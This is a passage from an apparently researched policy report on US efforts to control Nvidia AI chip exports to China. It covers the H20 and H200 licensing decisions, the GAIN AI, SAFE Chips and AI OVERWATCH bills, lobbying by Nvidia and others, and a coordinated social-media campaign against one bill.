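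Moolenaar also objected to how the administration judged the H20. Trump called the chip "obsolete" and Sacks called it "deprecated", which was fair by American standards. Moolenaar replied that the chip should be compared with those China could make in large numbers. By that standard the H20, with its fast memory, was very good. He proposed a limit that would change over time to stay slightly above what Chinese chips could do. This is close to Lutnick's "one step ahead", so they disagreed mostly about how large the step should be.

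A more basic problem is that China does not want to be dependent. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that Beijing buys foreign technology to learn how to replace it. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode about the H20, one speaker asked how addicted China was willing to become, and whether the United States could use the addiction later. China told its technology companies to halt H20 orders after Lutnick's "addicted" remark, which Chinese leaders found insulting, according to 3DTested, which cited the Financial Times.

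Sales could also help American chips at the expense of American AI models, and this is where Nvidia's interests differ most from the country's. Moolenaar noted that DeepSeek gives its models away and warned that the world might adopt Chinese models trained on American hardware. Nvidia would then still have sold its chips, but American AI developers would have lost customers.

The podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, mentioned another argument for selling chips to China, which is that China may be less likely to start a war in Taiwan if it relies on chips TSMC makes there. The argument is hard to test, and it would matter only if China bought enough chips to need them.

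### The H20: a halt, a reversal and a price

The Trump administration at first tightened the controls. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for export to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Officials said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to a filing to investors (Nvidia, 2025).

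Some evidence supported that concern. Moolenaar's letter cited reports that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had trained a large model on H20s. He thought the training had almost certainly required a cluster large enough to count as a supercomputer under American rules, which takes about 4,550 H20s.

Nvidia first expected the halt to cost up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In May, it reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025).

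In mid-July Nvidia announced that it was applying to resume sales and expected approval. Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade agreement under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. Sacks defended the reversal as a way to take business from Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). These justifications differ because the United States was giving up little for the magnets if the chips were harmless enough to sell on their merits, but if they were a real concession, the administration had traded away a security control, as its critics in Congress feared.

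The Commerce Department began issuing licences on 8 August. Three days later Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. He said that he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang had negotiated it down.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, called this a "creative taxation" scheme disguised as security policy. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Associated Press that "export taxes are unconstitutional" and that he did not expect the arrangement to last. The Constitution forbids Congress from taxing exports. The Sun Malaysia reported that officials said they would comply with the law but did not know how or when the payments would begin.

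Nvidia was uneasy about the arrangement too. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late August that the government had not published a regulation requiring the 15% payment. The company warned in a filing that such a request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay, Fortune (2025) reported.

The new licences brought in little money. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the halt began. It sold none to China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Fortune (2025). By November it had earned only about $50 million from the H20 under the new licences, according to Game Industry Library, a site that summarises company filings. The government's 15% share of that would be about $7.5 million.

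### The H200 approval

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would receive 25%. The newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, were "not part of this deal". According to a copy of his post (Trump, 2025), he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, who "responded positively". The January 2026 rule set the conditions for these sales, and the payment took the form of an import tariff.

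Officials saw selling the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwell chips and selling nothing, which they thought would help Huawei, according to Pakistan Today (2025). Nvidia said that letting the Commerce Department vet customers would "strike a thoughtful balance" (Fortune, 2025).

The H200 was much harder than the H20 to justify under Lutnick's rule. Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that it was more than six times as powerful as the best American chip then available in China. The two chips' total processing power scores support this. He also judged it better than anything Huawei planned to make for at least two years. If staying "one step ahead" was enough to keep Chinese companies buying, the administration did not need to offer a chip that much more powerful.

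McGuire estimated that selling China three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would at least triple the computing power the country could add that year. Chinese developers might then catch up with American ones, and Chinese cloud companies could build data centres abroad. He assumed that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy as many of the chips as Nvidia wanted to sell.

Within days, Sacks was no longer sure that the approach would work, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). "They're rejecting our chips," he said of China on 12 December, citing news reports. Nearly a year later, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, with no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

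This weakens the dependence theory, which required China to buy in large quantities. It also means the large shipments of H200s McGuire warned about had not arrived. Liu's prediction that China would put self-sufficiency first has held up better than the dependence theory or McGuire's warning.

### Huang's access to Trump and Lutnick

Huang dealt directly with Trump several times in 2025. Trump said that Huang had asked him to ease the export limits, according to *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (Ruwitch, 2025). The two men met on 6 August, two days before the first H20 licences, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia, AMD Agree to 15% Chip Revenue Share With US*, which cites the Financial Times. They met again on 3 December, five days before the H200 announcement.

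The dates suggest that Huang had influence, but not how much. The administration had announced the H20 reversal three weeks before the August meeting, so Huang probably helped there to settle the price and release the licences. The H200 decision came after weeks of discussion among Trump's advisers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Huang may have been decisive in December, but others also argued for sales.

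Huang did not always succeed. In the autumn he asked Trump to raise AI chip sales with Xi, but the request caused fighting within the administration and was "ultimately shot down" (Axios, *Scoop*). But Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the GAIN AI Act, said that Trump had discussed chip sales with Xi (MacKenzie, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*). Both accounts could be right if the presidents talked about chips in general but not about the sales Huang wanted.

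Nvidia's best-documented link to Commerce Secretary Lutnick was its general counsel, Tim Teter, who called him frequently. There is less evidence of how often Huang dealt with Lutnick.

### Where Nvidia and the White House differed

The White House was more willing than Nvidia to track exported chips. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 recommended that Commerce and two White House offices "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to make sure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. The plan also proposed that Commerce work with intelligence officials to find where smugglers were diverting chips, and carry out more checks on buyers in high-risk countries.

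Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed on 5 August that officials were discussing "software or physical changes" to chips to track them better. He had not personally talked to Nvidia or AMD about it, according to Bloomberg's *US explores better location trackers for AI chips, official says* (2025). Nvidia would accept optional software but opposed controls built into its hardware, so a physical change could have gone further than it wanted.

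The plan made less difference than supporters of the Chip Security Act might have hoped. It proposed to "explore" location verification with industry rather than require it by law, and it set no deadline. But it made the idea harder to dismiss as one that only Nvidia's opponents took seriously.

The tracking policy also worked against the sales policy. The week before Kratsios spoke, China summoned Nvidia, partly over whether the H20 could be tracked (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). The administration was trying to make China rely on American chips while saying publicly that it wanted to know where they were. Nvidia had asked only for the sales policy, but it had to reassure customers about both.

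Nvidia and the White House also disagreed about Blackwell. Trump had suggested that he might allow a weaker version of the chip to go to China, but important Cabinet members opposed it, according to Transport Topics. Sacks had said in July that the United States should not sell China its best and latest chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). The GAIN AI Act was therefore a rare bill on which Nvidia and the White House wanted the same result.

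### How the act came out of the defence bill

The act's supporters had a strong position in the Senate, where Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, both backed the act. Wicker put the text in his manager's amendment, a package of changes that a chairman assembles for the floor, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The House passed its own defence bill on 10 September without a matching provision, so the act's supporters would have to win over House negotiators.

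By late September, Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. The administration said the act would conflict with its strategy of selling into as many markets as possible and with its recent agreements on sales to China. Officials also warned that extra paperwork could drive foreign buyers to other suppliers, Mintz reported.

Elizabeth Warren, one of the act's sponsors, and seven other members of Congress asked on 17 September whether Sacks had stayed too long in his temporary government post. The law limits such posts to 130 working days a year, to prevent conflicts with private business.

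The Senate passed its defence bill on 9 October with the GAIN AI Act still in it, so Sacks's first attempt failed. Banks then narrowed the act. Former security officials and other experts wrote to congressional leaders asking them to keep it in the final defence act.

The rewrite addressed many of the White House's complaints. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argued that the new text advanced Trump's own programme for exporting American AI, because it restricted sales to China but made it easier for American companies to build data centres overseas. The argument is persuasive for countries other than China.

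But the White House still opposed the act, which suggests that sales to China had become the main issue. Trump's advisers were considering H200 sales to China at about this time, and the act would have put conditions on them. If Trump wanted to use chip sales in talks with Xi, he had reason to avoid such a law, whatever he thought of Nvidia.

On 19 November Axios reported that the White House Office of Legislative Affairs, which handles the president's dealings with Congress, had joined Sacks's effort. Officials were calling key lawmakers, including Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, and telling them to oppose the act. Axios, citing four sources, put the act's chances of staying in the defence bill at "slim to none".

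Huang came to Washington on 3 December, met Trump and visited the Capitol. Outside the office of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, he told reporters that he was there to "answer questions about AI". He later called the GAIN AI Act "even more detrimental to the United States" than the AI Diffusion Rule and said lawmakers were "wise" to leave the GAIN AI Act out of the defence act, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

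Huang's meeting with Trump probably did not decide the act's removal, although TechRadar noted that lawmakers removed it "not long after" the two met. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) was timed at 12:50 p.m. in Washington on the day of the meeting, and negotiators had already left the act out by then. The White House had also been working against it for more than two months. The meeting may have helped keep the act out, since Bloomberg's source warned that the situation could still change.

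The final text that negotiators released a few days later did not include the GAIN AI Act. Neither chamber had voted separately on removing it.

### Who could block it

Several people could have stopped the act at this stage, and most of them could have done so privately.

| Who | How they could stop the act | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee | Give it up in talks with the House | Supported it |
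| Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee | Refuse a provision that their own bill lacked | Axios and Bloomberg gave none |
| Chairs of the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees | Withhold the consent that negotiators usually seek | Axios and Bloomberg gave none |
| Mike Johnson and Steve Scalise, House Republican leaders | Press negotiators to drop it | White House officials asked Scalise to oppose it |
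| President Trump | Veto the whole defence act | His staff lobbied against it |

Neither Axios nor Bloomberg named the lawmaker who finally refused to include the act. The refusal most likely came from the House leadership, because the White House was calling Scalise and the House bill had no such provision. Wicker and Reed could have insisted on keeping the act, but they would have risked delaying the whole defence bill for one provision that the president opposed.

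The evidence of White House involvement is much stronger. Axios and Bloomberg both reported that officials lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence act, and their reasons had been public since September. Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act and lost, despite their larger lobbying budgets.

### The SAFE Chips Act

On 4 December, the day after news of the removal, six senators introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips (SAFE Chips) Act. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, led the group, which also included Tom Cotton. The bill would have written the existing limits on chip sales to China into law, so that the administration could not loosen them by regulation.

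The GAIN AI Act would have allowed sales to China once American buyers had been offered the chips first. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence for an advanced data-centre chip going to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, even if American demand had been met. Like the final GAIN AI Act, it would also cover companies elsewhere whose parent company is in one of those countries.

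The sponsors wrote numerical limits into the bill so that BIS could not free a chip simply by editing its own control list. A chip that reached any one of the limits would be under the ban. The H20 and H200 compare with them as follows:

| Test | Limit | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing power | 4,800 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Total processing power, if performance density is at least 1.6 | 2,400 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
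| Performance density, if total processing power is at least 1,600 | 3.2 | About 2.9 | About 19 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | 4,100 | About 4,000 | About 4,800 |
| Speed of links to other chips (gigabytes a second) | 1,100 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory and link speeds added together | 5,000 | About 4,900 | About 5,700 |

The H20 falls just under all six limits in the SAFE Chips Act, so Nvidia could have kept selling it, but the H200 exceeds five of them. The sponsors aimed to ban any chip more powerful than those the administration already licensed for China, according to *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), from Senator Pete Ricketts's office. The bill was therefore more lenient on the H20 than the GAIN AI Act, which covered that chip, but much stricter on more powerful chips. It would also have stopped AMD and Google from selling advanced chips, according to Bloomberg's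 *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025).

The bill's duty to refuse licences has no end date, which makes it stricter than the ban of at least 30 months described in news reports and Ricketts's own summary. After 30 months, Commerce could change the technical limits if a majority of the End-User Review Committee agreed. The committee is made up of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Commerce would first have to brief Congress on how the change would affect Chinese AI companies and China's military, and on how the United States would keep its lead in computing.

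Congress would have had no vote on such a change, and everyone on the committee works for the president, so a determined administration could have raised the limits in 2028. But it would have had to defend the decision in advance and change the rule for every seller, rather than make an exception for one company or deal.

Ricketts presented the bill as support for Trump, saying it would codify "President Trump's current AI chip limitations". Four days later, Trump approved the H200. The bill would then have overturned his policy, and Republicans who voted for it would have been voting against him. *SAFE Chips Act of 2025*, a page on the tracking site wtfvote.us, lists no action on the bill after the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee on the day it was introduced.

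## A vote for Congress on chip sales: the AI OVERWATCH Act and its opponents

In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip far more powerful than anything on sale there. The earlier debate over the GAIN AI Act had been about who could buy chips first, on the assumption that some would go to China. Now Trump's critics in Congress wanted a say in whether such chips could be sold to China at all.

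Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act ten days after the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compared the oversight he proposed with the way Congress reviews arms sales.

### How a chip sale would reach Congress

Mast rewrote the bill in January 2026 and offered a later text as an addition to the defence bill in June. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would send a sale of H200s to China through four steps:

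1. Nvidia applies for a licence, and Commerce and the other departments review the application.
2. If Commerce means to approve it, it sends the application and the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The papers name the buyer, the quantity and the conditions.
3. Commerce waits at least 30 days, or 60 if it sends the papers between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer recess.
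4. If Congress enacts a joint resolution against the sale within 30 days, Commerce cannot issue the licence. If Congress does nothing, Commerce can.

The bill covers the same chips as the final GAIN AI Act, including the H20, and likewise reaches foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers and be signed by the president, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Under Mast's bill, a sale goes ahead if Congress does nothing. An earlier bill from Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, would have blocked each shipment to China until Congress passed a resolution allowing it, according to Congress.wiki, so either chamber could have stopped a sale by not voting.

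The papers sent to Congress would also have to include several certifications, which might stop more sales than the vote would. Commerce would have to certify that enforceable safeguards ensure the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence or surveillance work, and that the government has no information to the contrary. It would also certify that the sale would not harm the supply of chips to Americans, the US lead in total computing power, or national security.

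Khawam (2026) pointed out in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that an honest official would struggle to sign the first of these certifications for Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. But the bill sets no penalty for a certification that turns out to be wrong, so an administration that wanted the sale might sign anyway.

The bill would also cancel every existing licence for these chips on the day it became law. Commerce would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after it gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. The text gives no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could shorten or prolong the freeze by how quickly it wrote one.

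### The ban on the most powerful chips

Under Mast's first version, any chip could be licensed. In January he added a category of "restricted" chips that Commerce must never license for a country of concern, even if Congress has no objection to the sale. A chip is restricted if its total processing power is at least 21,000, or if its total processing power is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21.

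The H200 scores 15,832 and has a density of about 19, so it is just below both limits. Nvidia's best Blackwell chips exceed them. The ban therefore didn't affect Trump's H200 decision, and it wrote into law his refusal to sell Blackwell.

For a chip that first went on the market after 1 January 2026, the score limit is much lower, at 4,800, or less if the chip is dense. Nvidia could apply to sell the H200 in China but not a new chip with the same score. Khawam describes this as a way to stop companies designing chips that fall just within the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. It would only partly do so, because a new chip with the H20's score and density would still escape the ban, which does not depend on memory speed, the H20's main strength. Nvidia would need a licence for such a chip, and Congress would get its 30 days' notice.

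The text gives this ban no end date, although news reports called it a two-year ban. Starting 24 months after it delivered the strategy, Commerce could change the limits if a majority of the departments on its licensing committee agreed and the change would not harm national security.

### What arms sales suggest about the vote

Mast took his procedure from the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed foreign weapons sales since 1976. The executive branch must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a large sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. FDD Action (2026), which endorsed Mast's bill, cited this history as a reason to apply the same process to AI chips.

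Congress's record on blocking arms sales is less encouraging. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against such sales, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale. In 2019, both chambers voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

A veto would do the same to a vote against a chip sale. If every member voted, opponents of the sale would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override the veto. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If the president used all of them, both chambers would have to pass the resolution within about 18 days of receiving the papers and then override the veto before day 30.

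Arms-sale review does have an effect, but mostly before the formal notice. The State Department confidentially shows the committees a planned sale 20 to 40 days before that notice. If a chair or senior minority member places a "hold" on it, the department usually waits and negotiates. This custom grew up around the 1976 law, and Mast's bill would not require the Commerce Department to adopt it. Khawam also argues that formal notice makes a sale public, so an unpopular one hurts a president politically even if Congress cannot stop it.

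Later drafts weakened the vote further.

| Provision | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Joint resolution to block a sale | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fast procedure for that resolution | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on the most powerful chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| When Commerce may change the limits | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |

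The fast procedure mattered most. Mast's original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), used the Senate rules for arms sales, which let supporters force a resolution out of committee and onto the floor. Without those rules, party leaders can decline to schedule a vote, and the joint-resolution clause adds very little because Congress can already pass a law against any sale it dislikes.

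Jim Banks introduced the Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren. It kept the notice, the certifications and the ban but had no joint resolution, so popular descriptions of the bill as a congressional veto over chip sales do not fit it.

### The committee vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted against it, and a third Republican, Darrell Issa of California, voted "present". Neither Barr nor McCormick explained his vote at the meeting, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

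Until then the bill's sponsors had all been Republicans. Democrats supported it after Mast added the ban on the most powerful chips, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), a news item posted by Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, would have preferred to ban the H200 too and had introduced a bill to do that. He accepted Mast's version because it would delay H200 sales and let Congress review them.

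The committee agreed on much less than the 42–2 vote suggests. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a nonbinding statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security, and the committee rejected it along party lines. Republicans were willing to give Congress a right to review sales in general, but not to say that their own president had approved a dangerous one. Many of them would have to say so to override a veto.

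Mast presented the bill as support for Trump's policy. His committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), emphasised that it would put security conditions from the January H200 rule into law. The bill would do that, but it would also cancel every licence issued under the rule. Mast said the administration had given "technical assistance" with the rewrite. Agencies often help draft bills they have not endorsed, and David Sacks openly opposed this one.

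The bill then needed time on the House floor. Majority Leader Steve Scalise had not taken a position on it, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). White House officials had lobbied him against the GAIN AI Act two months earlier.

### The campaign on social media

Six days before the committee met, about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking the bill on X. They included Laura Loomer, an activist with 1.8 million followers, Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, and Ryan Fournier. The bill had attracted little public attention until then. ModelRepublic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* collected the posts and compared their wording. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, published the article.

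Seven accounts wrote that the bill would "strip" Trump of power, or used similar wording. Three named Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, and two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two posts misspelled "AI" with a lower-case L in place of the capital I. People rarely make this mistake when typing, so the two accounts probably copied from the same text.

Some of the claims were false. One post called the sponsors "a long list of degenerate Democrats", although every sponsor was a Republican. Others warned that Jeffries would gain a veto over China policy or could "greenlight" sales. The bill gives Congress no power to approve a sale that Commerce has refused. To block a sale, a Democratic House would have needed the Senate's agreement and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

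Sacks shared one of the posts, which claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were orchestrating the bill, with the comment "Correct." He may have meant only the post's argument about presidential authority. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but that he himself would advise against it.

Republicans on the committee thought somebody was paying for the campaign. Bill Huizenga said people were "literally being paid" to hold these opinions, and Warren Davidson of Ohio blamed foreign governments and corporate lobbyists. Mast accused Jensen Huang and his "paid minions."

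None of them produced evidence of a payment. ModelRepublic found that several of the accounts had apparent links to past campaigns by Influenceable, a public relations firm that has paid conservatives to post, but said it did not know whether the firm was involved in this one. Neither Nvidia nor Influenceable answered its questions. The Daily Caller News Foundation also noted the lack of direct evidence. At least some of the posts very likely had a shared source, but political groups often send friendly commentators suggested wording without paying them, so the similarities do not show whether anyone paid for the posts, or who did.

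Supporters also ran an organised campaign. Americans for Responsible Innovation sent Republicans on the committee a fact sheet answering the bill's critics. FDD Action and the conservative think tank American Compass endorsed the bill, and so did Microsoft, according to ModelRepublic. The posts do not seem to have changed many votes in committee. They may have mattered more to House Republicans outside the committee, who had not worked on the text and had primary voters to think about.

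### Who should decide, and how quickly

Huang opposed the bill himself. "Export control has been assigned to Commerce for good reason," he said in January, adding that one government body to enforce the law was "plenty". Other opponents argued that a president negotiating with China needs to be able to offer or withhold chips without asking Congress.

The constitutional version of this argument is weak. The president's power over exports comes from Congress, which has taken some of it back before. Its defence act for 1999 moved commercial satellites to the stricter list for weapons, after concern about technology reaching China. No court has struck down the arms-sale procedure in 50 years.

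The practical objection is stronger. A president who promised H200s to Xi Jinping could not be sure of delivering them for at least a month, and under the June text could not promise a Blackwell chip at all. Whether this is a defect depends on whether one thinks chip sales should be open to negotiation. Mast thought they should not be. He said that if the chips were for playing games on an Xbox, Huang could sell as many as he liked, but that this was about "the future of military warfare".

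"Congress is not a good regulator," Issa told the committee, and he wanted to make sure the review would not delay chip production. A licence decision can already take 90 days. The notice period would bring the total to four months, or five in summer, and the buyer would not know until the end whether the sale could go ahead.

Issa suggested moving Congress's review to the start of the process, where it could run alongside the departments' own and save at least a month. However, Congress would then be judging an application before Commerce had settled the conditions, which matter a great deal to the bill's supporters. The sponsors could have answered part of the complaint by exempting small orders, but the June text has no minimum order size.

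Opponents also objected on commercial grounds that China would buy from Huawei instead. The research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, and Huawei's to reach about 50% (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

This shift happened while the US government was allowing more sales, so it is poor evidence against the bill. Nvidia received licences for the H200 in May 2026 and reported that sales of the chip to China were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Beijing had told Chinese companies to hold back on buying the chip. With so few H200s going to China, a 30-day wait would have cost Nvidia little in 2026.

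The ban on newer chips could cost much more, since it would shut Nvidia and AMD out of a market that Khawam values at tens of billions of dollars. But the government was already refusing to allow Blackwell sales there, so the companies stood to lose only the chance that it would change that policy.

Supporters feared what would happen if China did start buying. Khawam calculates that even with the January rule's cap on shipments, China could buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. In its fact sheet, Americans for Responsible Innovation also cited Chinese admissions that the country could not win in AI without better chips. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the House committee, for example, that Alibaba's leading AI scientist had put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world within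 five years at 20% at most and blamed the shortage of computing power.

### Renting chips and making them

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia chips can rent time on them at a data centre in Malaysia and run its software over the internet, so no chip crosses China's border. The 2018 export control law deals with moving goods, software and technology, and it is unclear how far it lets BIS control this kind of remote use.

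The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by giving BIS explicit power to require licences for remote access to controlled items. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It was the least specific of the chip bills in this dispute, which may help explain the margin. It named no chip, banned nothing, and left BIS to decide when to require a licence. Nvidia lobbied on the bill, but its filing does not show whether the company supported or opposed it.

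The MATCH Act deals with the machines that make chips. It is directly relevant to the argument about Huawei, because Huawei can replace Nvidia only if Chinese factories can produce enough advanced chips, which requires foreign equipment. Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate bill with Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim.

The bill has two stages, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Commerce and State departments would first work with allied countries that make the equipment to get them to adopt controls on sales to chipmakers in adversary nations. If an ally did not, the United States would apply its own export controls to that country's companies.

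The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes the deep ultraviolet lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. American technology companies also opposed the bill, partly on diplomatic grounds. They have a point, because the second stage would punish the allies whose cooperation the first stage depends on. But an American ban achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese company can supply a similar machine, and an ally has less reason to give up those sales without the threat of punishment.

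Nvidia's interest in the MATCH Act is less obvious than its interest in the other bills. Restricting China's supply of chipmaking machines would limit how many chips Huawei, Nvidia's main rival there, could make. If Nvidia's real worry was Huawei's growth, the bill offered a way to slow it without reducing Nvidia's own sales.

### Three bills in the defence package

At the end of June, Mast and Huizenga tried to add their bills to the House version of the 2027 defence act. Mast filed the AI OVERWATCH text and Huizenga filed a version of the Chip Security Act, each as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The Rules Committee could still refuse to allow a vote on the amendments.

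Supporters did better in the Senate. According to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), reports emerged in mid-July that the Senate's defence bill would include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, said China "firmly" rejected the insertion of such "negative content" and warned of damage to supply chains.

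Banks announced on 15 July that he had secured a place for his bill. His summary, which appears in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), describes a milder measure than the one he had introduced in April:

- The ban on the most advanced chips would last 18 months.
- Before licensing less advanced ones, Commerce would certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine American supply, break existing controls on buyers and uses, or help unauthorised parties gain remote access.
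- Each export would need its own licence, with no blanket approvals.

The summary mentions no vote by Congress, which fits the April text. The bill had begun as a way for Congress to block sales, but it now mostly required the administration to explain them, and it put a time limit on its only absolute ban. The promise about American supply also brought back part of the GAIN AI Act.

The three measures were less certain to become law than Banks's word "secured" implies. Roger Wicker had agreed to put them in his manager's amendment, which still needed a vote on the Senate floor. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Senate leaders did not expect to take it up until after the November elections. The GAIN AI Act, by contrast, already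 had Senate approval when it went into negotiations. Neither Chow nor Roll Call reported that the House had put any of the three measures in its bill.

### The autumn lobbying

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a joint letter to congressional leaders on 3 September. The groups asked the leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence act and also criticised the MATCH Act. Roll Call, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic was an exception to the industry's opposition.

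The letter's main complaint about the Chip Security Act was that "merely creating the impression" of more government control over American technology is harmful. This is a version of Nvidia's argument about trust, and it is hard to answer because redrafting the bill cannot remove an impression. But almost any export control gives foreign buyers that impression, so the argument would count against nearly all of them, and the companies were not asking Congress to abolish them all.

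Senate Democrats used Xi's state visit to Washington later that month to demand votes on the bills. Schumer said at a news conference that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", and Warren wanted Huang kept away from the talks. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". He did not say whether the White House supported the three measures.

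Politico reported on 29 September that Nvidia and AMD were seeking the administration's help. According to Mills's account of that report, both companies had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials in the preceding weeks, hoping they would persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the AI OVERWATCH Act and parts of the Chip Security Act. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended the state dinner for Xi a week earlier, and Huang was due to meet Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, on the day the report came out.

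Mills doesn't report what the companies said in these contacts, and the meeting with Trump and Johnson was about AI in general. But the approach makes sense, given the White House's success against the GAIN AI Act.

The chip companies were competing with the rest of American business for Congress's attention. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), published on 6 October, went to the four leaders of the Armed Services committees. The Chamber backed measures on cybersecurity, military procurement and data centres in orbit. The first changes it requested were to drop limits on share buybacks by defence contractors and to protect companies' rights in technical data.

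## The inquiry into Nvidia and the company's change of position

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. US authorities suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Jensen Huang later told senators that he had not believed she was a spy, that the government had never given him a security briefing about her, and that he had never given her confidential information.

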